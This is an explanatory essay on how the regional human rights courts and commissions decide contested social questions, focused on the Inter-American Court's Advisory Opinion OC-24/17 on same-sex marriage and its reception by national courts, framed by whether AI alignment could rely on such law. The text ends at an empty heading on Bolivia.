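# How the European, Inter-American and African human rights systems decide contested social questions, and whether an AI could follow them

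## The three regional systems and what their decisions bind

A regional human rights system consists of a treaty that a group of neighbouring states has ratified and one or two bodies that hear complaints against those states. The three with a court are the European, the Inter-American and the African. Between them they have ruled on same-sex couples, changes of legal gender, abortion, insults to religion, hate speech and indigenous peoples' land, all of which the societies they cover disagree about.

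These rulings have lately drawn interest from people who design AI systems, because they need an account of the values those systems should follow. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed universal human rights because people recognise them across cultures. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) proposed a narrower basis, negative rights (roughly, rights not to suffer interference), and wanted principles that are both widely accepted and specific enough for engineers to implement. Specificity is hard to achieve because a treaty article on private life or free expression runs to a few lines. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) had already asked which human rights an AI should follow, and concluded that the idea needed much fuller mapping.

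One reply is that the treaties are vague but the case law fixes their meaning. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that law is more concrete than the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave, because courts test legal rules in real disputes and precedent accumulates. They grant that law remains ambiguous and contested. One can check whether their argument holds for human rights. If it does, the three systems' decisions on a contested question should yield an answer that an AI could follow.

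How firmly a decision settles a question depends partly on how closely the court follows its own earlier decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares judging with AI alignment, covers only common-law countries, where precedent binds later courts fairly tightly. The regional courts are less strict about precedent. The European Court, for instance, does not consider itself formally bound by its earlier judgments, though it says it will not depart from them without good reason.

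### Who belongs to each system, and who can bring a case

The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Anyone who claims that one of these states has violated their Convention rights can apply directly to the Convention's court in Strasbourg, after trying the national courts. Since 1998, every state in the Convention has had to accept such applications. The reform of that year also abolished the commission that used to filter cases. Europe therefore has a single body that interprets the Convention, and a very large number of judgments.

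The Inter-American system still has both a Commission, in Washington, and a Court, in San José. About two dozen states are parties to the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969, and twenty of them accept the Court's power to decide cases against them. A person, group or NGO must first complain to the Commission. Only the Commission or a state can then send the case to the Court, and a state is unlikely to do so. The United States and Canada have not ratified the Convention, so the Court cannot give judgment against them, but the Commission can still examine complaints against them under the American Declaration of 1948.

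In Africa, the gap between the number of states that have joined the treaty and the number that accept the court is even wider. According to Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026), 54 of the African Union's 55 member states are parties to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, all except Morocco. The African Commission, based in Banjul, hears complaints under the Charter. The African Court, in Arusha, was established by a separate 1998 protocol, which 34 states have ratified. Under Article 34(6) of the protocol, the Court can receive a case from an individual or an NGO only if the state concerned has also made a declaration accepting such cases. An NGO must also have observer status with the Commission.

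As of July 2026, seven states had such a declaration in force: Burkina Faso, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger. Five others had made one and withdrawn it. Counts from earlier in the year give eight. The Citizen's *All eyes on Samia as African Court opens judicial year in Arusha* (2026), published on 2 March, still listed Tunisia, whose withdrawal took effect on 7 March according to the joint statement *Tunisia's withdrawal of individuals and NGOs access to the African Court* (International Commission of Jurists, 2025). The number could rise again. The Citizen's *Tanzania now moves to rejoin continental court* (2026) quotes a deputy minister confirming that Tanzania's government had begun discussing how to restore its declaration.

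People elsewhere on the continent have to go through the Commission, which can refer a case to the Court if the state has ratified the protocol. The Commission has done so three times, all between 2011 and 2013, and a state has brought a case once.

The resulting case law is lopsided. Amnesty International counts 363 complaints in the Court's first twenty years and 147 cases decided on the merits, meaning that the judges ruled on whether the state had violated a right. Those 147 cases concern eleven states, with more than twice as many against Tanzania as against the other ten combined. Most of the complaints that reached the Court came out of Tanzania's criminal justice system. The main subjects are fair trials and elections, and women make up less than 3% of the applicants. A press release that accompanied the report, Amnesty International's *Africa* (2026), adds that there are very few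 cases against states in the north, centre and south of the continent. A lawyer who cites "African case law" on a social question may therefore be relying on only one or two decisions, and those may come from the Commission rather than the Court.

### What each kind of decision binds

The bodies in these systems produce at least five kinds of text, and a reader who treats them all as statements of human rights law will soon make mistakes.

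A contentious judgment, a court's ruling in a dispute against a state, has the most force. All three systems oblige the losing state to comply. A judgment can require the state to pay compensation, and the Inter-American and African courts also order changes to legislation. But the judgment binds only that state, so if Italy loses a case in Strasbourg, Poland does not have to carry out the ruling. Poland still has a reason to change its law before it faces a similar case, because the Court would probably decide the same facts the same way against it.

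An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question put to it outside a dispute. In Europe, the highest national courts can request one if their state has accepted an optional protocol in force since 2018. Under the protocol's express terms, these opinions are not binding. African opinions likewise offer guidance to states, and the African Court has given only four. Member states and organs of the African Union can request them, as can African organisations that the Union recognises, but the Court has read "recognises" narrowly. For an NGO, observer status at the African Commission is not enough; it needs the same status with the Union's Executive Council, or a memorandum of understanding with the Union. In the Americas, the extent to which advisory opinions bind is disputed. This matters because the Inter-American Court's main ruling on same-sex marriage, OC-24/17, is an advisory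 opinion.

Like a judgment, a commission decision resolves a complaint against a particular state after both sides have argued, but it ends in recommendations that lack a judgment's binding force. The International Commission of Jurists accordingly describes the African Commission as quasi-judicial. The Inter-American and African commissions both expect states to act on their recommendations, and in the Americas a state that ignores them risks having the case sent to the Inter-American Court.

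The general comment ranks below it. In a general comment, an expert body explains how it reads a treaty provision without deciding a case. The committees that monitor United Nations treaties write many of these, and the African Commission has adopted the practice. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, correctly explain that UN general comments clarify treaty duties without being formally binding. A few pages later, when describing the sources for their test of AI models, they group general comments with treaties as instruments that carry "determinate legal force". This small mistake is easy to make because a general comment is usually clearer than the treaty and so more tempting to quote.

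Resolutions rank last. In them, a commission or political assembly states a position or urges states to act, and they may contain hardly any legal reasoning. No treaty sets the order of these lower ranks, and a closely argued general comment can carry more weight with a national judge than a thinly reasoned commission decision. The distinction between a contentious judgment and everything else is much firmer.

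The table lists what the three systems have produced on social questions. The entries are examples.

| Kind of output | European system | Inter-American system | African system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious judgment | Same-sex couples, gender recognition, abortion, blasphemy, hate speech | Indigenous land, discrimination over sexual orientation, the killing of a trans woman, criminal punishment linked to pregnancy loss | Land of the Ogiek people in Kenya, women's rights in marriage and inheritance in Mali, speech about genocide in Rwanda |
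| Advisory opinion | Legal parenthood after surrogacy | OC-24/17, on same-sex couples and gender identity | Vagrancy laws |
| Commission decision | None today, as the Court is the only body | Indigenous land, abortion | Land of the Endorois people in Kenya |
| General comment | None | None under that name; the Commission publishes thematic reports | Abortion under the Maputo Protocol, the 2003 protocol to the African Charter on the rights of women |
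| Resolution | Council of Europe assembly, on discrimination over sexual orientation | General Assembly of the Organization of American States, on sexual orientation and gender identity | African Commission, on violence over sexual orientation or gender identity |

Sexual orientation best shows how decisions on the same subject can differ in legal force. The European system has a long line of judgments, the Inter-American system has an advisory opinion and a few judgments, and the African system has a resolution. The wording may be similar, but a government must obey a European judgment against it, while the African resolution only urges governments to act.

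States also do not always obey judgments that bind them. All of the African Court's judgments bind the state that lost, but Amnesty International calls full compliance with them "extremely low".

### Four ideas that the courts use

Much of the disagreement between the systems comes from how closely each court supervises states, and the judges have a vocabulary for this.

The margin of appreciation is the room that the European Court leaves states to choose how they comply with a right. In 2011, for example, the Court allowed Italy to keep crucifixes in its state-school classrooms, treating the choice as in principle within Italy's margin. It did not say that Italy had to hang crucifixes or that other states should.

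How wide the margin is depends in part on European consensus, the degree of agreement among European states' laws. Suppose that forty of the 46 states let adults change their surname freely. The other six would find their restrictions hard to defend in Strasbourg, whereas an even split would probably lead the Court to leave each state to its own rule. (The surname figures are invented. In real cases lawyers argue over how to count, and over whether the laws in question are really alike.)

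Under the Inter-American doctrine of conventionality control, national judges must test domestic law against the American Convention as the Inter-American Court interprets it. For example, a judge faced with an amnesty that shields soldiers from trial for murdering prisoners must ask whether the Convention, as the Court interprets it, allows such an amnesty. If it does not, she must refuse to apply the law as far as her powers permit. The doctrine is in tension with the margin of appreciation, because it requires national judges to follow the regional court's interpretation where the European Court of Human Rights would often defer to theirs.

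A positive obligation is a state's duty to act to secure a right, not just to avoid interfering with it. If a woman repeatedly reports that her former husband has threatened to kill her, and the police do nothing, the state may have violated her right to life even though no official touched her. All three systems accept such duties. They matter a good deal on social questions because a claim that requires the state to act, such as a couple's request to register their relationship, tends to meet more resistance than a demand that the police leave them alone.

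### Agreement, conflict and silence

On any of the contested questions, the systems may agree, they may conflict, or at least one may not have addressed it.

Two systems agree only when they reach the same conclusion on the same question. If two courts both condemn violence against gay men, a reader can infer nothing about whether they agree on marriage. The decisions should also be of comparable rank, or the difference should at least be stated, because a judgment and a resolution that reach the same conclusion are weaker evidence of a common rule than two judgments.

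Two systems conflict, as the term is used here, when they answer the same question differently. Often they differ on minimum standards, with one court requiring something that another leaves to states' choice. A government could then satisfy both by meeting the stricter standard. The conflict is harder to resolve when one system requires what another forbids. No state is a party to two of these treaties, so no government has to obey two regional courts at once. A company whose AI system answers users on three continents lacks that protection and would notice even the milder kind of conflict.

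The fact that a court has never condemned a practice does not show that the treaty allows it, because courts rule only on the cases brought to them. Two men in Kenya who want the state to recognise their marriage cannot take that claim to the African Court themselves, because Kenya ratified the Court's protocol without making the declaration that lets individuals bring cases directly. The lack of a ruling on their claim is therefore evidence about access to the Court, not about what the Charter requires. The Charter binds Kenya whether or not anyone can sue. If a suitable case did reach the Court, the judges would be interpreting duties that Kenya took on when it ratified the Charter, and the absence of an earlier ruling would not be a defence.

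Amnesty International reports that the African Court rejected 111 complaints before reaching the merits, close to half of them because the applicants had not first exhausted domestic remedies. These dismissals settle whether the Court may hear a complaint, but they do not change the right itself.

A ruling that a matter falls within a state's margin of appreciation differs from silence, even though the practical effect on the applicant can be the same. The judges have heard the argument and decided that the Convention lets states choose, at least for now, since the margin can narrow as European laws converge. This is much closer to permission than silence is, but the permission is given to states. The Italian ruling, for example, lets Italy choose whether to hang crucifixes in classrooms without settling whether it should.

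One body in a system may address a subject that another has not. None of the seven landmark rulings that Amnesty International selects from the African Court's first twenty years concerns sexual orientation, gender recognition or abortion. But the African Commission has adopted a resolution on violence based on sexual orientation and a general comment on abortion, though neither text binds states in the way a judgment would.

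## Advisory Opinion OC-24/17 on same-sex marriage

In May 2016 Costa Rica put five questions to the Inter-American Court. The first three concerned changes of name to match a person's gender identity, and the last two concerned same-sex couples but did not mention marriage. The fourth question was whether the American Convention obliges a state to recognise all the patrimonial rights (rights over money and property, such as pensions and inheritance) that arise from a same-sex relationship. The fifth was whether, if so, the state must have a legal institution to regulate these relationships.

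The answer came in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion OC-24/17* (2017), which seven judges adopted on 24 November 2017 and the Court published on 9 January 2018. It went well beyond property. Three of its eight formal conclusions deal with couples:

| Point | Conclusion | Paragraphs cited in support | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The Convention protects the family ties of same-sex couples | 173–199 | 7–0 |
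| 7 | States must recognise and ensure all the rights that derive from those ties | 200–218 | 7–0 |
| 8 | States must give same-sex couples full access to every mechanism in domestic law that protects families, including marriage | 200–228 | 6–1 |

### What the Court had already decided

Article 1(1) of the Convention forbids discrimination on a list of grounds that ends with "any other social condition". The Court interpreted that phrase to include sexual orientation in *Atala Riffo and Daughters v. Chile*, a contentious judgment of February 2012. Chile's Supreme Court had transferred custody of three girls from their mother, Karen Atala, to their father because she was living with a woman. Jorge Contesse, writing for the American Society of International Law in *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' Advisory Opinion* (2018), identifies the judgment as the first in which the Court treated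 sexual orientation as a protected category.

In 2017, the judges also relied on *Atala Riffo* for the premises that the Convention does not protect any single model of the family and that a lack of consensus within some countries about the rights of sexual minorities is no reason to restrict those rights. In *Duque v. Colombia* (2016), the Court ruled for a man who could not claim his late partner's pension on the terms available to heterosexual couples.

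Costa Rica accepted all this but told the Court it was unsure how far the ban on discrimination reached. The premises of OC-24/17 therefore come from judgments that bound Chile and Colombia, but neither case was about marriage.

### From "family" to marriage

In paragraph 173, the Court reads Costa Rica's question as being about couples with emotional ties, and observes that the Convention usually protects such couples through its provisions on the family. The Court therefore turns from property to Article 17, on the rights of the family, and Article 11(2), which forbids arbitrary interference with private and family life.

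Neither article defines "family". The Court follows the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and interprets the word by its ordinary meaning, its context, and the treaty's object and purpose. It finds no fixed ordinary meaning, since single parents, adoptive parents and grandparents bringing up a grandchild all count as families (paragraphs 176–181). The drafters of the American Convention never discussed same-sex couples (186). But the Court regards human rights treaties as living instruments, and cites the International Court of Justice for the presumption that states which use generic terms in a long-lasting treaty expect their meaning to evolve (187–188). It concludes that states must recognise and protect the family ties of same-sex couples (191), and extends this protection to every right that domestic law attaches to the family ties of heterosexual couples (199).

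Marriage is a harder question because Article 17(2) refers to the "right of men and women of marriageable age to marry". The Court says in paragraph 182 that these words expressly protect one model of marriage without making it the only one. If that is correct, the text does not prevent same-sex marriage, but a duty to provide it must have another source.

The Court finds that duty in equality. Paragraph 220 holds that any difference in the way heterosexual and same-sex couples can form a family fails a strict test, because no purpose acceptable under the Convention could make the difference necessary or proportionate. The surrounding paragraphs dispose of the justifications that governments usually offer:

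- *Lack of consensus.* The Court repeats the rule from *Atala Riffo* (219).
- *Procreation.* Treating it as the purpose of marriage would demean couples, married or not, who cannot or do not want to have children (221).
- *Religious or philosophical conviction.* The Court acknowledges how much such convictions matter to those who hold them, but refuses to use them as a guide to what the Convention requires. The secular and religious spheres should coexist, with neither forced into the other (223).
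- *A separate institution.* A civil union with exactly the effects of marriage would serve no purpose except to mark same-sex couples out with a stigmatising label. Two types of formal union, divided by sexual orientation, are therefore discriminatory (224).

Paragraph 225 adds an argument from autonomy, that the free choice of whom to marry is part of a person's dignity. A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Gender Identity, and Equality and Non-discrimination of Same Sex Couples* (2018), uses this principle to explain why the Court reached more progressive conclusions than the European Court. It also notes that OC-24/17 rejects a margin of appreciation.

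The Court accepts that reform may be politically complex and take time in some states, and urges those states to pursue it in good faith (para. 226). Until they change their law, they must give same-sex couples all the rights that come with marriage (paras. 227–228). The Court calls this situation transitional but sets no deadline.

### Where the argument is weakest

Up to paragraph 218, states appear to have a choice. Paragraph 217 says that they can adopt various administrative, judicial and legislative measures. In paragraph 218, the Court recommends extending existing institutions, including marriage, as the simplest and most effective option. It also invokes the pro homine principle, the rule that the norm more favourable to the person prevails, to hold that the Convention would protect such an extension once a state had made it. By paragraph 220, states no longer have that choice. The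 table above shows a division at the same point, since all seven judges accepted a conclusion based on paragraphs 200–218. The majority's grounds for extending that conclusion to marriage are in the next ten paragraphs.

Of these, paragraph 224 matters most in practice, because a civil union is the compromise a reluctant legislature is most likely to offer. The Court argues that a government which grants identical rights must explain why it uses a different name, though it cites no evidence that civil unions stigmatise the people in them. The obvious explanation is that many citizens understand marriage as the union of a man and a woman, often for religious reasons, and want the law to keep that meaning. Paragraph 223 excludes religious and philosophical conviction as a standard, so the argument about labels works only for readers who already accept that exclusion, which the Court defends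 in a few sentences.

The Court also treats consensus unevenly. It spends eleven paragraphs (206–216) on laws and rulings in the region that favour same-sex couples, and at paragraph 226 it describes their spread as representing the progressive interpretation of the Convention. It thus treats supportive laws as evidence of what the treaty has come to mean but gives no weight to their absence elsewhere. This is partly justified, because a minority's rights would offer little protection if they depended on the agreement of the majorities that deny them. But it does not explain how the Court knows, except by looking at what states do, that the meaning of "marriage" has changed, as it asserts at paragraph 222.

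### Judge Vio Grossi's reading of the text

Judge Eduardo Vio Grossi voted for points 6 and 7 and against point 8. He says he takes no position on whether same-sex unions are desirable. In his view, states are free to introduce them, and the only issue is whether the Convention already obliges states to open marriage to same-sex couples.

His main argument is that the majority did not properly apply the Vienna rules. When states signed the Convention in 1969, "marriage" ordinarily meant the union of a man and a woman, and he quotes the Spanish Royal Academy's dictionary as evidence. The context supports this reading, because nearly every other right in the Convention belongs to "everyone" or "every person", whereas Article 17(2) names men and women. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also refer to men and women when they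 deal with marriage. No later agreement between the parties has changed the meaning, and they have no common practice, since he counts six of the 23 parties with laws on same-sex marriage. The majority's survey seems to support only five (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay), which helps his case.

He adds that evolutive interpretation cannot override clear words. It can show how an existing right applies to a new situation, but if judges simply read current social attitudes into a treaty, those attitudes become the source of law. He also argues that Article 17(2) takes precedence over the general ban on discrimination in Article 1(1), because it deals specifically with marriage and has its own non-discrimination clause. He thinks that since the treaty itself describes marriage as the union of a man and a woman, that description cannot be discriminatory under the same treaty.

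Article 17(2) lets domestic law set the conditions for marriage, so long as these "do not affect the principle of nondiscrimination". Much depends on whether the requirement that spouses be of different sexes is one of those conditions. If it is, the non-discrimination clause applies to it, and the majority's result follows fairly directly. If it is instead part of what the treaty means by marriage, the clause applies only to other conditions, such as a ban on interracial marriage. Vio Grossi explicitly takes the second view, but the majority does not address the question.

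The majority could also have replied that the words "men and women" do not specify whom each may marry, and may be there to give women the right on equal terms with men. The Universal Declaration gives this reading some support, because its article on marriage goes straight on to guarantee spouses equal rights. The Court does point out (184–185) that two related instruments, the American Declaration and the Protocol of San Salvador, give the right to form a family to "every person" or "everyone". That is good evidence about families but weaker evidence about marriage, which neither provision mentions. The International Court's presumption likewise suits a generic word such as "family" better than the phrase "men and women". On the text alone, Vio Grossi has the stronger argument. The majority's case depends on whether a general commitment to equality should control the reading of an older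 and more specific phrase. Courts that treat constitutions and rights treaties as living instruments have often thought it should.

His own position also has a weakness. He voted for point 7, under which the state must recognise all the rights that derive from a same-sex family relationship. Yet he writes (paragraph 71 of his opinion) that a state commits no international wrong if it decides not to regulate same-sex unions at all. He tries to reconcile the two by reading the question as concerning only patrimonial rights, but point 7 has no such limit.

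He also objects to the passage on religion. He argues that by singling out the convictions of opponents, the Court risks suggesting that these people are against human rights and that others may silence them. He sees nothing improper in people arguing from their religious, political or moral beliefs, because laws in a democracy emerge from contests between such beliefs. However, the majority denied only that these beliefs can determine what the Convention means, and did not deny anyone's right to argue from them.

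### Judge Sierra Porto on rights without a statute

Judge Humberto Sierra Porto also wrote separately, though he agreed with every conclusion. His opinion explains his votes on points 3 and 5, which concern the procedure for changing identity records, not marriage. Some Costa Rican institutions insisted that only a statute could introduce such a procedure. Sierra Porto replies that the requirement of a statute exists to protect people when the state restricts their rights, and that it would be perverse to use it to stop the state from securing a right. In his view, Convention rights have direct effect, and an executive regulation will sometimes be enough. He recalls that in 2016 the Court refused to let the absence of legislation delay access to in vitro fertilisation in Costa Rica. He adds that parliamentary majorities may abuse the rights of minorities.

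He does not apply this reasoning to couples, but it affects how one reads the transitional duty. If a government or a court can give effect to a right without waiting for parliament, a deadlocked legislature is a poor excuse for delay. Paragraph 228 allows for this, since it lists administrative and judicial measures alongside legislative ones. Vio Grossi finds the transitional passage contradictory because it requires states to open marriage but lets them provide equal rights without it for now. He considers it unclear whether a state in that position is breaking international law. The passage sets no deadline, which makes his complaint hard to answer.

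### Can an advisory opinion create a new duty?

Contesse observes that the Court's answer covered all rights, although Costa Rica had asked about patrimonial rights. The Court maintains at paragraph 25 that it is not confined to the literal terms of a request. But a broader answer more closely resembles legislation, which Vio Grossi would leave to states. The Convention has procedures for amendments and additional protocols, and states can decline to ratify a protocol. If judges reach the same result by interpretation, a state loses that option, as well as the chance to enter a reservation to an obligation it did not foresee.

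Another drawback of the procedure was that an opinion could affect a pending complaint. Someone who had complained to the Inter-American Commission about Costa Rica's refusal to let same-sex couples marry or to recognise their unions asked the Court to reject the request, fearing that the opinion would covertly settle the dispute without the remedies of a normal case. The Court replied that pending petitions do not by themselves prevent it from giving an opinion (24). The procedure also had no defendant state to argue for its marriage law. Costa Rica's president at the time had campaigned for the rights of same-sex couples and, according to *Gender Identity, and Equality and Non-discrimination of Same Sex Couples*, welcomed the result.

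Still, the judges heard more than one side. They received 91 briefs, nine of them from member states, and forty participants spoke at a two-day hearing in May 2017. The head of Costa Rica's Catholic bishops' conference submitted a brief, as did ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation. Few contentious cases attract so many views. But the process could not oblige a reluctant government to appear and defend its own law.

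### Whom the opinion binds

Article 68 of the Convention obliges states to comply with the Court's judgment "in any case to which they are parties". Article 64, which lets member states of the Organization of American States (OAS) consult the Court, imposes no such obligation. Vio Grossi concludes that an advisory opinion binds nobody, including the state that asked for it. He reasons that an opinion has no parties, so binding states by it would deny them the chance to defend themselves. It would also indirectly bring countries that never ratified the Convention under the Court's authority. A state may choose to give these opinions force in its own legal system, but then the obligation comes from domestic law.

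In OC-24/17, the majority of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights says that the Convention binds every organ of a state that has ratified it, and that these organs must take account of advisory opinions as well as judgments when they exercise conventionality control (26). For other members of the OAS, the opinion is a source of guidance (27) and has "legal relevance" (28). The majority does not say that the opinion itself is binding, so its claim is more careful than many summaries of it. On this view, the Court is declaring a duty that parties took on when they ratified the Convention, rather than creating a new one.

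The two sides are closer than they look. Vio Grossi accepts that an advisory opinion warns states of the likely outcome if someone brings a case against them, and he calls this a preventive form of conventionality control. The warning is serious for states that accept the Court's contentious jurisdiction, because the same institution would hear the case. But he seems right that, under treaty law, the opinion has no binding force of its own. A party to the Convention that disagrees with point 8 can say that it accepts the treaty and thinks the Court has misread it. Because an advisory opinion does not end that argument as a judgment against the state would, the thin reasoning on Article 17(2) matters more.

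A contentious judgment on access to marriage would settle the point for the losing state. Three prominent later judgments on LGBTI people were about other matters. *Azul Rojas Marín v. Peru* (2020) concerned torture by police, *Vicky Hernández v. Honduras* (2021) the killing of a trans woman, and *Pavez Pavez v. Chile* (2022) a lesbian teacher whom the authorities removed from religious education. Anyone relying on point 8 should therefore cite it as advisory unless they can name a judgment that applies it.

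## How national courts in the Americas received OC-24/17

When the Inter-American Court published OC-24/17 in January 2018, most parties to the American Convention did not let same-sex couples marry. Couples in several of these states asked national judges to apply the opinion. The highest courts of Costa Rica and Ecuador ruled in their favour, while those of Chile, Peru, Honduras and Panama ruled against them. In 2026 Guatemala's Constitutional Court turned down a first request, and a lower court in Bolivia ordered the registry to marry one couple.

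### Costa Rica

Costa Rica's government, which had asked for the opinion, announced that it would comply in full, and the justice minister called the opinion binding. One same-sex couple arranged to marry on 20 January 2018. Two days before the wedding, the council that supervises notaries instructed them not to marry same-sex couples until the legislature changed the Family Code or the Supreme Court struck down the code's ban.

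The opinion also came out less than a month before a presidential election. Fabricio Alvarado, an evangelical candidate from a small party, National Restoration, said that the Court had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty. Within days his support in the polls rose from between 3% and 5% to 17%, putting him first. Carlos Alvarado of the governing party, who favoured same-sex marriage, also gained support. The two met in a runoff on 1 April that some media called a de facto referendum on same-sex marriage, and Carlos Alvarado won with over 60% of the vote. But National Restoration had won 14 of the legislature's 57 seats, and by July only nine deputies had declared support for same-sex marriage. Most of the others who took a position would accept only civil partnerships.

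On 8 August 2018, in decision 2018-12782, the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled on challenges to Article 14(6) of the Family Code, which listed same-sex marriage among the marriages that are "legally impossible". One of the challengers argued, according to *La autonomía de la función electoral desafiada* (2019), that the drafters of the Constitution had not foreseen such marriages but had not expressly prohibited them either. The Chamber started from its own case law on sexual orientation discrimination, according to a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court, *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad 12782-2018* (SCJN, 2020).

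A majority found for the challengers. The operative part, quoted by the state's legal office, the Procuraduría General de la República (2026), relies on paragraph 226 of OC-24/17, where the Inter-American Court accepts that some states will need time to change their law. The Chamber gave the legislature 18 months, after which the ban would lapse. The full text is more than 250 pages long and took almost three months to appear (Valverde Mesén, 2018, *Sentencia sobre Matrimonio Igualitario*). The 18 months began when it was published in the judicial bulletin on 26 November 2018. Conservative deputies tried and failed to postpone the deadline, the legislature passed no law on marriage, and same-sex couples could marry from 26 May 2020.

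OC-24/17 had set no deadline, but the Chamber set one and ensured that same-sex marriage would become legal if the legislature did not act by then. Nine of the 57 deputies had declared their support, so an order simply to legislate would probably have produced either no law or a civil union, which the Inter-American Court had already rejected as a substitute for marriage.

In 2006 the same Chamber had upheld the limit on marriage by five votes to two. The main change by 2018 was OC-24/17, and the Chamber already had a doctrine that gave it force. Article 7 of Costa Rica's Constitution ranks treaties above statutes, and in 1995 the Chamber had held that the Inter-American Court's interpretation of the Convention has in principle the same value as the Convention itself, in both contentious cases and advisory opinions. The 1995 decision put into effect a 1985 advisory opinion against requiring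 journalists to join a professional association, so Costa Rica took ten years to comply. Judge Vio Grossi's view that an advisory opinion binds a state only if the state's own law makes it binding fits Costa Rica well.

A recent ruling went further by applying OC-24/17 to a marriage that predated it. Laura Flórez-Estrada and Jazmín Elizondo, two of the challengers in 2018, had married in 2015, while the statutory ban was in force, because the civil registry had mistakenly recorded one of them as male. The state sued in 2016 to annul the marriage. A family court in San José rejected the claim in June 2026, relying on OC-24/17 to find the marriage valid, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica's Landmark Same-Sex Marriage Stands as Court Tosses Annulment Case* (2026). The result makes sense if the opinion declared a duty that Costa Rica already had, as the Inter-American Court maintains.

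### Ecuador

Article 67 of Ecuador's Constitution describes marriage as the union of a man and a woman. A provincial court in Pichincha, hearing a claim by a same-sex couple, asked the Constitutional Court whether OC-24/17 was compatible with that article, according to the opening of the Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Sentencia No. 11-18-CN/19 (matrimonio igualitario)* (2019).

On 12 June 2019 Ecuador's Constitutional Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution allowed same-sex couples to marry. The majority treated OC-24/17 as an authoritative reading of the American Convention that Ecuadorian judges had to apply. It reasoned that Article 67 of the Constitution recognises the right of heterosexual couples to marry without denying it to anyone else, and that the Convention extends the right to same-sex couples. The Inter-American Court had used the same argument for the phrase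 "men and women" in Article 17(2) of the Convention. In a companion ruling the same day, also by five to four, the Constitutional Court removed the Civil Code's requirement that spouses be a man and a woman.

The dissenting judges thought that only a constitutional amendment could open marriage to same-sex couples. Their reading of Article 67 was the more natural one, since a definition of marriage normally excludes unions that do not fit it. The majority's stronger argument rests on Article 424, which says that human rights treaties prevail over other legal norms when they recognise more favourable rights. But that argument still depends on accepting the Inter-American Court's view of what the American Convention on Human Rights requires.

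### Chile, Peru, Panama and Honduras

In Chile and Peru, the couples asked courts only to recognize their foreign marriages. In June 2020, Chile's Constitutional Court ruled five to four against two women who had married in Spain and had a child. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the leading opinion found no discrimination in Chile's marriage law.

In November 2020, Peru's Constitutional Tribunal voted four to three to reject a similar claim from a man who had married in Mexico City. In June 2022 it refused to recognise two more foreign marriages. In *Peru* (2022), Agencia Presentes accuses the Tribunal of ignoring both OC-24/17 and Peru's own Civil Code. Peruvian law allows legal acts performed abroad to be registered unless they offend public order or good morals. The public order exception lets a reluctant judge refuse registration without deciding what the Convention requires.

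Panama's Supreme Court rejected the substance of OC-24/17, although the government had indicated in 2018 that it would accept the opinion. On 16 February 2023 the judges upheld the Family Code's restriction of marriage to a man and a woman. The Tico Times' *Panama’s Supreme Court Rules Against Same-Sex Marriage* (2023) quotes the court as calling the restriction "objectively and reasonably justified", because society has an interest in giving precedence to unions that can continue the human species. The Inter-American Court had considered and rejected this argument from procreation. The Panamanian judges also held that equal marriage was "no more than an aspiration" rather than a human right, according to Worthy News' *Panama rejects same-sex marriage in landmark court case; not a ‘human right’*. The Tico Times wrongly calls OC-24/17 a "binding judgement" that applied to Panama.

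Since 2005, Article 112 of the Honduran Constitution has prohibited marriages and de facto unions between people of the same sex and denied effect to those formed abroad. In January 2021, three years after the opinion, the Honduran Congress raised the majority needed to amend the provision from two-thirds to three-quarters. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge in January 2022 on the ground that same-sex marriage would violate the Constitution and the Family Code. In September 2022 the challengers took the ban to the Inter-American Commission. If the Commission finds a violation and refers the case, the Inter-American Court could have to rule in a contentious case on a question it has so far addressed only in an advisory opinion.

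### Guatemala's order of July 2026

In March 2022 Guatemala's legislature passed a bill that would have expressly prohibited same-sex marriage and increased the penalties for abortion. The vote was 101 to eight, according to NPLA's *Verbot der gleichgeschlechtliche Ehe soll verfassungswidrig werden* (2026). A week later, after protests, the legislature shelved the bill by 119 votes to 19, according to figures relayed in Washington Blade's *Guatemala lawmakers table same-sex marriage ban bill* (2022). The Civil Code of 1963 therefore still governs marriage, which Article 78 defines as a union in which a man and a woman live together, have children and help each other.

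In July 2026 Asociación Lambda, an LGBT rights group, asked Guatemala's Constitutional Court to strike out the references to a man and a woman and to procreation. According to Infobae's *La Asociación Lambda impugna ante la corte la prohibición del matrimonio igualitario* (2026), Lambda argued that Article 47 of the 1985 Constitution protects the family without defining it as heterosexual, and that OC-24/17 extends marriage to same-sex couples. Lambda also recalled that Guatemala had said during the 2017 advisory proceedings that each state should open a domestic debate on legislating for same-sex unions.

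Two evangelical organisations answered with an open letter. Infobae's *Organizaciones evangélicas rechazan impugnación al artículo 78 del Código Civil* (2026) reports their view that Article 78 merely develops Article 47, which commits the state to promoting the family on the basis of marriage. Their argument explains why marriage has constitutional importance, but it does not establish who may marry, which is the point in dispute.

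Crossmap News' *Guatemala's top court unanimously rejects same-sex marriage challenge* (2026), dated 24 July, suggests in its headline that the case is over, but its summary refers to a "provisional challenge". The court can provisionally suspend a law before giving judgment if the law is clearly unconstitutional and could cause irreparable harm. Prensa Libre's *CC frena cobro de parqueo en Antigua Guatemala* (2026) describes this power in an unrelated case about parking charges. Most likely, the judges unanimously refused to suspend Article 78 while the case continued. NPLA's report of 5 August supports this reading, because it still presents the challenge as undecided and quotes a Lambda representative on how the court might rule.

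The July order is therefore better evidence of the case's prospects than of Guatemalan law. In refusing to suspend, the judges only declined to find the conditions for urgent relief. The case's prospects are still poor. *Buscan legalizar matrimonio igualitario*, an AFP report in Diario Extra, describes the court as controlled by judges linked to ultraconservative groups.

### Bolivia's one marriage

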